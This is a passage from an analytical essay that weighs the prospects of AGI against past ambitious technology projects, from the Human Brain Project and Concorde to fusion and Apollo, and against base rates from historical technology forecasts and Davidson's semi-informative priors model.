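Scientists already knew how to model individual neurons and small circuits, but they lacked the data to model a whole brain and did not know how much detail a useful model would need. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, many of them considered the goal far-fetched from the start. In 2014 more than 150 signed a letter protesting the project's direction and management.

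The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain. One of its most detailed maps covers about 5 million neurons in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 17,000 times as many.

The researchers still accomplished a lot. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications from 155 institutions. The researchers also produced an atlas of about 200 brain structures and started a 356-patient trial to test whether personalised brain models can make epilepsy surgery more successful. But Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, complained that he could see only "bits of the brain".

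The project received €607 million of the €1 billion it had been promised, which might be part of the explanation, but another €393 million seems unlikely to have closed a gap of that size. David Hansel, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the size of the grant was poor evidence that the goal was achievable, because funders who reward bold promises tend to receive promises that nobody knows how to keep.

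### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Between 1946 and 1961 the United States tried to develop a military aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. Uranium holds so much energy that such a plane could have stayed in the air far longer than one that burns fuel. The principle was sound, since a jet engine needs heat, which a reactor can provide. In 1948 a group of scientists called the Lexington Project concluded that nuclear flight could probably be achieved in about 15 years at a cost of well over $1 billion, but they could not guarantee success.

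Two companies worked on engines, according to a review by GAO, the US government's auditor. In General Electric's design, the reactor heated air that flowed straight through it. Pratt & Whitney planned to carry the heat from the reactor to the engine with liquid metal. Engineers ran jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground, but nobody built a prototype or flew a plane on nuclear power. By the time the government ended the programme in March 1961, it had cost about $1.04 billion.

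A nuclear-powered aircraft has to lift its reactor and enough shielding to protect the crew from radiation, while a reactor on the ground has no such weight limit. The US Department of Defense (2021) describes reactors of the 1950s as about the size of two stacked railway cabooses (American train crew wagons). It adds that an aircraft reactor had to meet much stricter requirements than one for a power station.

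The programme's goals also kept changing. GAO found that the programme alternated between doing basic research and trying to build a weapon quickly, and that facilities worth about $17 million were used little or not at all as a result. Meanwhile, ordinary aircraft improved and the Air Force developed ballistic missiles. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactors, worried that by the time it developed a suitable one, the military might no longer need it.

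GAO thought that such a difficult project needed more stable goals. Stable goals might have produced a nuclear plane, but missiles would still have taken over much of its purpose. Successful engine tests had shown that the principle worked, but the project could still fail because the plane was too heavy or because it was no longer needed.

### Supersonic airliners

Concorde is a much clearer example of demand risk. According to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*, a British committee concluded in 1955 that an airliner faster than sound was unfeasible, partly because it would need to take off and land at very high speeds. A year later government scientists published research on a slender triangular wing that revived interest in the idea. So engineers had a plausible method by 1962, when Britain and France agreed to build the plane, and they made it work. Concorde first flew in 1969, entered service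 in 1976 and carried passengers at twice the speed of sound.

It cost far more than planned. In 1962 the British government expected its contractors' share of development to cost £75 million to £85 million, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament. Their share eventually cost £574 million, about seven times as much, partly because of inflation. Development cost the two countries £1,126 million in total, according to Hansard (1981).

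Companies can sometimes recover high development costs by selling many copies, but Concorde's makers did not recover even the cost of building the planes. By the end of 1979, British manufacturers had spent £368 million on production and received £147 million, or 40%. French manufacturers recovered 46%. Only 14 planes entered commercial service, seven each with British Airways and Air France, and both airlines needed large subsidies to buy them. Flying Concorde later became profitable for these airlines, which had paid less than the planes cost to build.

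The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* (1964) mention officials' long-standing doubts about the aircraft's cost and usefulness. Then the oil shock of the 1970s made fuel much more expensive, and every airline with an option to buy Concorde dropped out, according to the London Review of Books' *Love that bird*.

The United States began its own supersonic airliner in 1963, largely out of fear that Concorde would dominate the market. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019) explains that few people doubted engineers could meet the technical goals. The crucial question was whether a plane that met those goals could make money. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates the government used, had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

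Each solution the engineers found created another problem. Boeing designed a wing that would change shape between slow and fast flight, but the machinery to move it was too heavy. A small plane would be uneconomical, and a large one would be loud. The government chose a large one, and the design grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. A supersonic plane trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosion, called a sonic boom. The original plan had likened the boom to thunder at close range, and the larger design would have made it more intense.

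In a 1964 test, the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight much weaker booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of those polled afterwards did not think they could learn to live with them. Two government reviews in 1969 were highly unfavourable, but President Nixon continued the project because he wanted America to keep its lead in air transport. Congress ended it in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion and before any of the planes had flown.

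The airlines' orders were poor evidence of demand, because an early order that an airline can cancel cheaply shows only that it would like the option to buy. BAE Systems counts 74 orders for Concorde from 17 airlines. According to HistoryNet, 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the American planes at the time of the cancellation, yet many airline executives had concluded that they could not afford them.

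AGI probably faces less risk of weak demand than Concorde did, because employers already pay people trillions of dollars a year for cognitive work. But they would not switch to an AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced, so a high price could still delay its use.

### Technologies that came late

#### Fusion

In nuclear fusion, light atoms join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could trigger fusion, but a power station needs to control it. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that someone would find a way to do this within two decades.

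On 5 December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a capsule of fuel, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The facility had cost about $3.5 billion to build, and its scientists had hoped to achieve this by 2012.

A prediction in 2013 that the facility would never achieve ignition would have been wrong. But a power station would need far more than ignition. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and the fusion reaction released only about 1% of that amount.

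ITER, an international reactor under construction in southern France, uses magnets instead of lasers to confine the fuel. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that its first experiments have been postponed to 2034, about 18 years after the original date, and that the latest delay will add about €5 billion to the cost. Tests in 2021 revealed a leak, which engineers traced to cracks of up to 2.2 millimetres, and they decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe. The cracks came from stress during manufacturing and from chlorine left over from silver plating, so they don't suggest that the physics is wrong.

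Construction has gone better recently. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core, almost six months ahead of schedule. They expect to install the last in about a year. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe has since finished making its last section of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that will contain the reaction. ITER is an experiment and will not supply electricity, even if everything now goes to plan.

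#### Self-driving cars

In 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. A year later five vehicles finished a course of 132 miles. Google started its own project in 2009, and by 2016 car companies were making confident promises. Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021.

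Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's management said profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A year earlier, California had suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

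Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, has done better than these two companies. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, and Waymo has an obvious interest in the result.

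Waymo's cars still drive only in areas the company has chosen. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the problem was nowhere near solved. He pointed to the small number of cars and to the staff who help them remotely. Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends on what was promised, since taxis now drive themselves around Phoenix but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could.

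Argo and Cruise failed because their owners stopped funding them before either had a profitable product, not because the technology was impossible or even decades away.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project

People who expect money to deliver AGI often point to three large American-led projects that succeeded.

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and in 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the element. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. The project spent most of its roughly $2 billion after that and tested its first bomb in July 1945.

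Most of the money went on factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the physicist Niels Bohr had thought that separating enough of it would require turning the whole country into a factory. He was nearly right, but the government was willing to build the factories. The scientists did not know which way of separating uranium would work best, so they tried several at once. In 1944 they found that their design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and had to invent another. The project still needed new ideas, but its physicists already knew what the factories had to produce.

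When President Kennedy committed the United States in May 1961 to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, only one American had been to space, for 15 minutes. But the theory of rockets was already decades old. The change in speed that a rocket can achieve is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A spacecraft in orbit around the Earth has to gain about 3.1 kilometres a second to reach the Moon. If its engine expels gas at 4.1 kilometres a second, its mass with fuel has to be e^(3.1/4.1) ≈ 2.1 times its mass without fuel. Just over half of what leaves orbit must therefore be fuel. Engineers could do this calculation before anyone built the rocket. No comparable formula tells AI companies how much computing power AGI requires, since scaling laws predict only a model's loss.

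Apollo cost about $25 billion. NASA practised each stage in turn, including orbiting the Earth, docking two spacecraft and flying around the Moon, before two astronauts landed on it in July 1969.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the roughly 3 billion pairs of chemical letters in human DNA. Scientists had been able to read short stretches since the 1970s, so the main task was to do it much faster and more cheaply. They could measure their progress by counting the letters they had read. The project finished in 2003, two years early and under budget, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

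The Human Genome Project was easier to finish because its goal left out the hardest part. When the project declared success, about 8% of the genome was still unread because its methods could not handle long repetitive stretches. Other scientists published the rest in 2022. Many of the medical advances people had hoped for took much longer than the sequencing.

### What the successes had in common

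In all three successful projects, researchers had a settled theory or had already demonstrated the core process before they spent most of the money. They also agreed on what would count as success and could measure their progress towards it. The Human Brain Project had none of these advantages for its main goal. Researchers on the Fifth Generation project could measure the speed of their computers, but not whether the computers were getting closer to understanding their users.

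These advantages do not guarantee success. Fusion scientists know the physics and can measure how much energy their experiments release, but fusion power is still decades late. Concorde had all three advantages and still lost money.

The successful projects also faced an easier test. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one customer, the US government, which was willing to pay almost anything, and a single bomb or landing was enough to prove success. The Moon landings ended in December 1972, partly because the government was no longer willing to pay for them. An airliner, by contrast, has to be worth its price to many customers, year after year.

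| Project | Cost at the time | Outcome | Link that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion | Fast parallel computers, but not the intelligent ones planned | Method |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | €607 million | Maps and tools, but no simulation of a whole brain | Method |
| Nuclear aircraft, 1946–1961 | $1.04 billion | Engines ran on the ground, but no plane flew | Practical method, and later demand |
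| Concorde, 1962–2003 | £1.13 billion for development | 14 planes in airline service | Demand at its price |
| American supersonic airliner, 1963–1971 | Nearly $1 billion | Congress cancelled it before a plane flew | Affordability and public support |
| National Ignition Facility | About $3.5 billion to build | Ignition in 2022 | Deadline, missed by ten years |
| ITER | About €5 billion for the latest delay alone | First experiments due in 2034 | Deadline, missed by about 18 years |
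| Argo AI and Cruise | Over $10 billion at Cruise alone | Both closed, while Waymo expanded | Deadline, then funding |
| Manhattan Project | About $2 billion | First bomb test in 1945 | None |
| Apollo | About $25 billion | Moon landing in 1969 | None |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | Most of the genome read, two years early | None |

AGI research falls between these groups. Engineers have a proven process for producing useful AI systems, which is more than the Human Brain Project had for its main goal, and they have many ways to measure progress. But they have no settled theory of what general intelligence requires, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed that they don't agree on what would count as achieving it.

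If AGI only needs more computing power, AI companies are like the Manhattan Project, whose scientists knew what its factories had to produce. If it also needs a new idea, they are more like the Fifth Generation project, whose engineers built impressive computers for a method that could not do what they wanted.

### How much these cases can prove

Nobody can work out a failure rate from this table, since most of its failures were included because they failed. Even if 95 of every 100 large technology projects succeeded, the other five would fill its first five rows. It would be just as easy to list ten failures or ten successes. The cases can show that well-funded projects sometimes fail, and how they fail.

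The same problem affects the advantages the successful projects shared, because it is easy to decide after a success that its theory was settled. In 1939, Bohr did not see building an atomic bomb as a straightforward engineering job, though the Manhattan Project looks like one now. A fair test would score many projects before anyone knew how they turned out.

People also often mistake a late technology for a failed one. By the early 1990s, many people considered the large AI programmes of the 1980s failures. Japan's Fifth Generation project had disappointed, and so had many expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Partly in response to Japan, the US Defense Department had also started a large AI programme that was supposed to produce tanks that could navigate on their own.

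Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, already existed. Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated a simple one in the late 1950s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers. The method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce the error. Most AI researchers continued to prefer other approaches for many years.

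In 2012 a neural network won the annual contest to classify photographs from ImageNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its designers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Their basic method was decades old, but it needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986.

This history is encouraging for people who expect AGI, but it does not vindicate the Fifth Generation project. The Japanese government's investment did little to bring about the success, which came from a different method on hardware that another industry had paid for. A project's failure is strong evidence against its method but much weaker evidence against its goal.

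A long run of failures should still reduce confidence in the goal. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology is out of reach, and a 50% chance that it is within reach, with a 5% chance of success each year. If nobody has succeeded after 20 years, the probability that it is within reach falls to

(0.5 × 0.95²⁰) / (0.5 × 0.95²⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.26

After 40 years it falls to about 11%. So the forecaster should become much more doubtful, but she never has grounds to say it definitely won't happen.

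She should lose confidence more slowly if researchers are making measurable progress. Without that condition, people could defend any failed technology by saying that it is merely late. Fusion experiments release far more energy than they did in the 1970s, and Waymo carries paying passengers on roads that no driverless car could have navigated in 2004. There has been no comparable progress on the nuclear-powered aircraft in the more than sixty years since the government cancelled it.

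## How often do ambitious technologies arrive when predicted?

Old forecasts are a fairer test than famous projects, because people wrote them down before anyone knew the results. The share that came true is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

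*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 5 meant that the forecast made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

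Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected about twice as many successes. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but they also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought that each item on the main list had more than an 83% chance. By comparison, when untrained people say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question, they are right 70% to 80% of the time.

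About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in each of the other eight fields. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends. When a technology keeps getting better and cheaper, more people can experiment with it, and their work helps keep the trend going.

The economist John Kay noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He observed that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of change in transport, medicines and new materials would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. He also pointed out that some forecasts failed for lack of demand. Automated department stores, for example, were technically feasible, but people did not want them.

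The good record of computing forecasts is encouraging for AGI, but companies already used computers in 1967, and computers only had to get cheaper to spread. AGI is comparable only if today's methods need nothing but more computing power to reach it. Many of the successful forecasts also relied on the same trend in electronics, so they are closer to one success than to many separate ones.

Albright's test has other limits. Kahn and Wiener worded many forecasts vaguely, and the judges differed greatly on how many had come true. Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they considered the same innovations, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold and which were obvious.

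### Forecasts from other periods

Earlier forecasters had a similar record. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did.

In Wise's study, predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. People were worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself, which is a reason to be especially cautious about claims of what AGI would do to the economy.

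*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. A related 2012 study that co-author Carie Mullins wrote for the US Defense Department found that forecasts based on measured trends did better on timing than those based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

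Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not tell why from their data. Forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. This finding is compatible with the long delays to fusion power and self-driving cars, because researchers can compare a predicted date with the actual date only if the event has happened. The comparison leaves out technologies that never arrived, so it doesn't show that a technology still missing today is as likely to come early as late.

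Investors and managers often rely on a different kind of forecast, the Hype Cycle. Each year the research company Gartner places fashionable technologies on a curve that rises to a peak of excitement, falls into disappointment and then climbs towards productive use. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed 20 years of these charts in an article that Machine Learning Times republished as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a summary by his firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well".

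*Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post, lists some of his conclusions. Many technologies died, while others progressed unnoticed. Some problems took much longer to solve than anyone expected, and Gartner missed major technologies as they were becoming mainstream. These are one investor's observations, not the scores of an independent panel. They also concern how well Gartner placed technologies on its curve, so they can't provide a success rate for the technologies themselves, which can succeed without following the curve.

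### Predictions of AI

People have also been predicting human-level AI for decades. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when a machine would match human cognitive abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

Whatever the year, the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. One cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important but is too far off to embarrass them during their career. The data did not fit another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

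Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

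| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the sample is small. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

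By 2012, the dates of 15 AGI predictions had passed, and all 15 had failed. The failures show that some people were too optimistic. But every prediction fails if its date passes before AGI arrives, so all 15 would have failed whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or never.

Armstrong and Sotala also give reasons to expect people to be bad at this task. Experts make better judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out. People can estimate fairly well how long a lot of routine work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

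### How long it takes to reach a known goal

Nobody can predict when a particular conjecture will be proved, but we can measure how often mathematicians succeed. AI Impacts studied notable conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, without deliberately choosing hard ones. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) reports that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. If that rate stayed constant, half of the conjectures would still be open after about 118 years.

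The conjectures make a good test because everyone agrees on what counts as success. But they show little about what heavy spending can achieve, because proving a conjecture doesn't require factories or customers.

Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, also listed 11 ambitious goals achieved in science and technology. The median time to completion was 75 years. He listed only successes, so the figure doesn't measure how often people reach such goals.

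### Turning failed attempts into a probability

Davidson's report is the most explicit attempt to estimate the chance of AGI from past failures to build it. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and asks what she should believe in 2021. Each year she has learned only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI, so she knows nothing about what AI systems can do.

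One way to estimate the chance of AGI is to use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by the end of 2036.

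But Laplace's rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. No sensible person would begin an ambitious research project with such high hopes. Davidson therefore starts with a much lower first-year chance, and his preferred figure is 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then

1 / (300 + n)

The chance falls over time because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. After 64 failures it is 1/364. The probability of another 16 failures, from 2021 to 2036, is

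(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

Every number except the first numerator and the last denominator cancels out. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

Repeated failure lowers the probability of AGI less than people might expect. Someone who started with an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 would lower it only to 1 in 1,064 after 64 failed years, and would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 1.5%. That figure is low almost entirely because she started out believing AGI would be extremely hard, so she can't justify it by citing researchers' failures since 1956.

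The yearly chances in this model shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, which makes AGI certain to arrive eventually if research continues forever. Davidson avoids this in his overall estimate by giving an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible.

#### Was AGI most likely in the first year?

The simple model oddly implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for decades and then slowly falls, which is more realistic.

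He kept the probability of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25% in every version. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because success became less likely in the early decades and more likely later. But he assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. Someone who knew that many were missing would have reason to lower the estimate.

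Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of separate attempts. A commenter on its LessWrong version replied that there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the idea useless. Research doesn't come in separate attempts, but Davidson argues that his results depend on how hard he assumes AGI to be, not on this simplification. His argument answers the complaint about separate attempts, but the 1 in 300 is still a judgment that other people can reasonably reject.

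### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's basic model counts each calendar year as one attempt at AGI, whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. He therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one attempt.

The effect depends on how fast the field grows. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, based on the growth of American research since 1930. For AI he used 11%, based on the number of published papers. At 11% growth, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a normal year, so 64 years of AI research count as about 159 normal years of failure. The next 16 count as about 40 more attempts. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then

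1 − (299 + 159) / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 0.08

The estimate doubles to 8% because there are now 2.5 times as many attempts, even though the extra failures lower each attempt's chance of success from 1/364 to 1/459.

Davidson's other option was to count each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. That amount was growing much faster than research, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more. For 2036, he gave nearly equal weight to the largest training run costing $100 million and to it costing $100 billion. Given what companies now spend on data centres, $100 million looks far too low.

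| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimate also depends on when serious attempts at AGI began. The 15% for computing power is partly due to the possibility that they began only recently, when computers became powerful enough to rival a brain. If so, most earlier failures are weak evidence about the chance of success now. With a high initial chance and a start in 2000, the estimate based on computing power rises to 28%.

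Davidson combined the three ways of counting and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He noted that people might be able to rule out AGI in the next few years by looking at the best existing systems. If there is no AGI by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

These 2021 forecasts exclude by design all evidence of how close AI is to human abilities. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. His 8% is therefore a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at what systems such as GPT-6 Astra can do, and shouldn't be anyone's final estimate today.

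### Which past cases should count?

Davidson chose his first-year chance of 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with four kinds of past or possible achievement. The last column below shows the result of applying his basic model to each figure, counting each calendar year as one attempt.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50 | 0.5% to 12% |
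| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 6% |

He considers the ambitious technologies most relevant and the conjectures least relevant, although the data on conjectures are the best. The figure for inventions that transformed society is based on the assumption that there have been only two such inventions.

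Davidson's limit on the yearly chance of success for technologies under development is a check on his whole method. A commenter on his EA Forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, radical life extension and fully immersive virtual reality. If each had a high yearly chance of arriving, we should expect frequent technological revolutions. Davidson set his limit at 1 in 100 by assuming that scientists were working on ten such technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than one would arrive every 20 years.

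The studies of old forecasts widen the disagreement because the success rate depends on which forecasts AGI is grouped with. The rate is about 80% for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and zero for the dated predictions of AI that had come due by 2012. AGI belongs to both classes and to many others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that all the main theories of probability face some version of it.

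Choosing the most similar cases helps only up to a point, because a narrower class contains fewer cases. Some choices of class also assume the answer. The computing forecasts that did so well were ones Kahn and Wiener already considered very likely, so someone who puts AGI in that class has in effect already decided that it is likely.

A base rate is still a useful check on confidence. Fewer than half of the American predictions from 1890 to 1940 came true. Applying that rate to Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list would have given an estimate much closer to the actual 45% than their own 90% to 95%, without requiring any knowledge of the individual technologies.

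The base rate also affects how strong the other evidence has to be. A forecaster who starts from 8% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 46 to reach 80%, while one who starts from 45% needs a ratio of about 5. Two people can therefore agree on how impressive progress in AI is and still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2036.

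## What happened to virtual reality, and does AGI resemble it?

A base rate pools many past cases, but people who doubt that AGI will arrive usually point to just one, virtual reality (VR). A VR headset shows each eye a computer-generated picture and redraws it as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer feels as if they are somewhere else. Engineers made this work, and Meta, which owns Facebook, lost more than $80 billion on the division that develops it, but most people still have no use for a headset.

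### Thirty-five years of headsets

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland and his students built a headset that tracked the wearer's head and drew simple outlines of three-dimensional shapes. It was so heavy that they hung it from the ceiling. The first commercial wave came around 1990, when Jaron Lanier's company VPL Research sold a headset for more than $9,000. Buyers also needed a powerful computer to draw the pictures. In 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a much cheaper device that stood on a table and displayed red images in 3D. Nintendo sold fewer than a million and dropped it within a year.

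The computers of the 1990s were too slow to draw a convincing world, so people could reasonably blame the hardware. Smartphones later made small screens and motion sensors cheap. Palmer Luckey founded the headset company Oculus in 2012, and John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, became its chief technology officer in 2013. Facebook bought the company for $2 billion in 2014, according to Tsing's *John Carmack Quits Chief Technology Officer Role at Oculus*.

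In 2016, when the first Oculus headset for ordinary consumers went on sale, Goldman Sachs expected annual sales of VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world, to reach $80 billion by 2025. Its most pessimistic scenario was $23 billion. In 2025 Meta's division for these products, Reality Labs, had revenue of $2.2 billion, including sales of smart glasses. Other companies sell headsets and software too, but their combined revenue would have had to be more than nine times Meta's to bring the total to even the pessimistic figure.

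Forecasts of headset shipments were no better. The research company IDC predicted in 2016 that companies would ship more than 110 million VR and AR headsets in 2020. By its later counts, they shipped about 6 million in 2020, 11 million in 2021 and 9 million in 2022.

The jump in 2021 followed the release of Meta's Quest 2, which cost $299 and worked without a separate computer. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that within about five years people would see the company as a "metaverse company" instead of a social media company. He used the word to mean a network of shared virtual spaces where people would meet, work and shop. In October he renamed the company Meta. According to Outlook Business' *Why Is Meta Shutting 'Horizon Worlds VR'*, he said the metaverse could reach a billion users. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main attempt to build it, reportedly attracted only a few hundred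 thousand users a month.

### How much Meta lost

Reality Labs lost more money every year from 2020 to 2025, according to Meta's annual results.

| Year | Operating loss of Reality Labs |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $6.62 billion |
| 2021 | $10.19 billion |
| 2022 | $13.72 billion |
| 2023 | $16.12 billion |
| 2024 | $17.73 billion |
| 2025 | $19.19 billion |
| Total | $83.57 billion |

Published totals differ mainly because they start from different dates. Counting from 2021 instead of 2020 gives about $77 billion, and Outlook Business reports nearly $80 billion.

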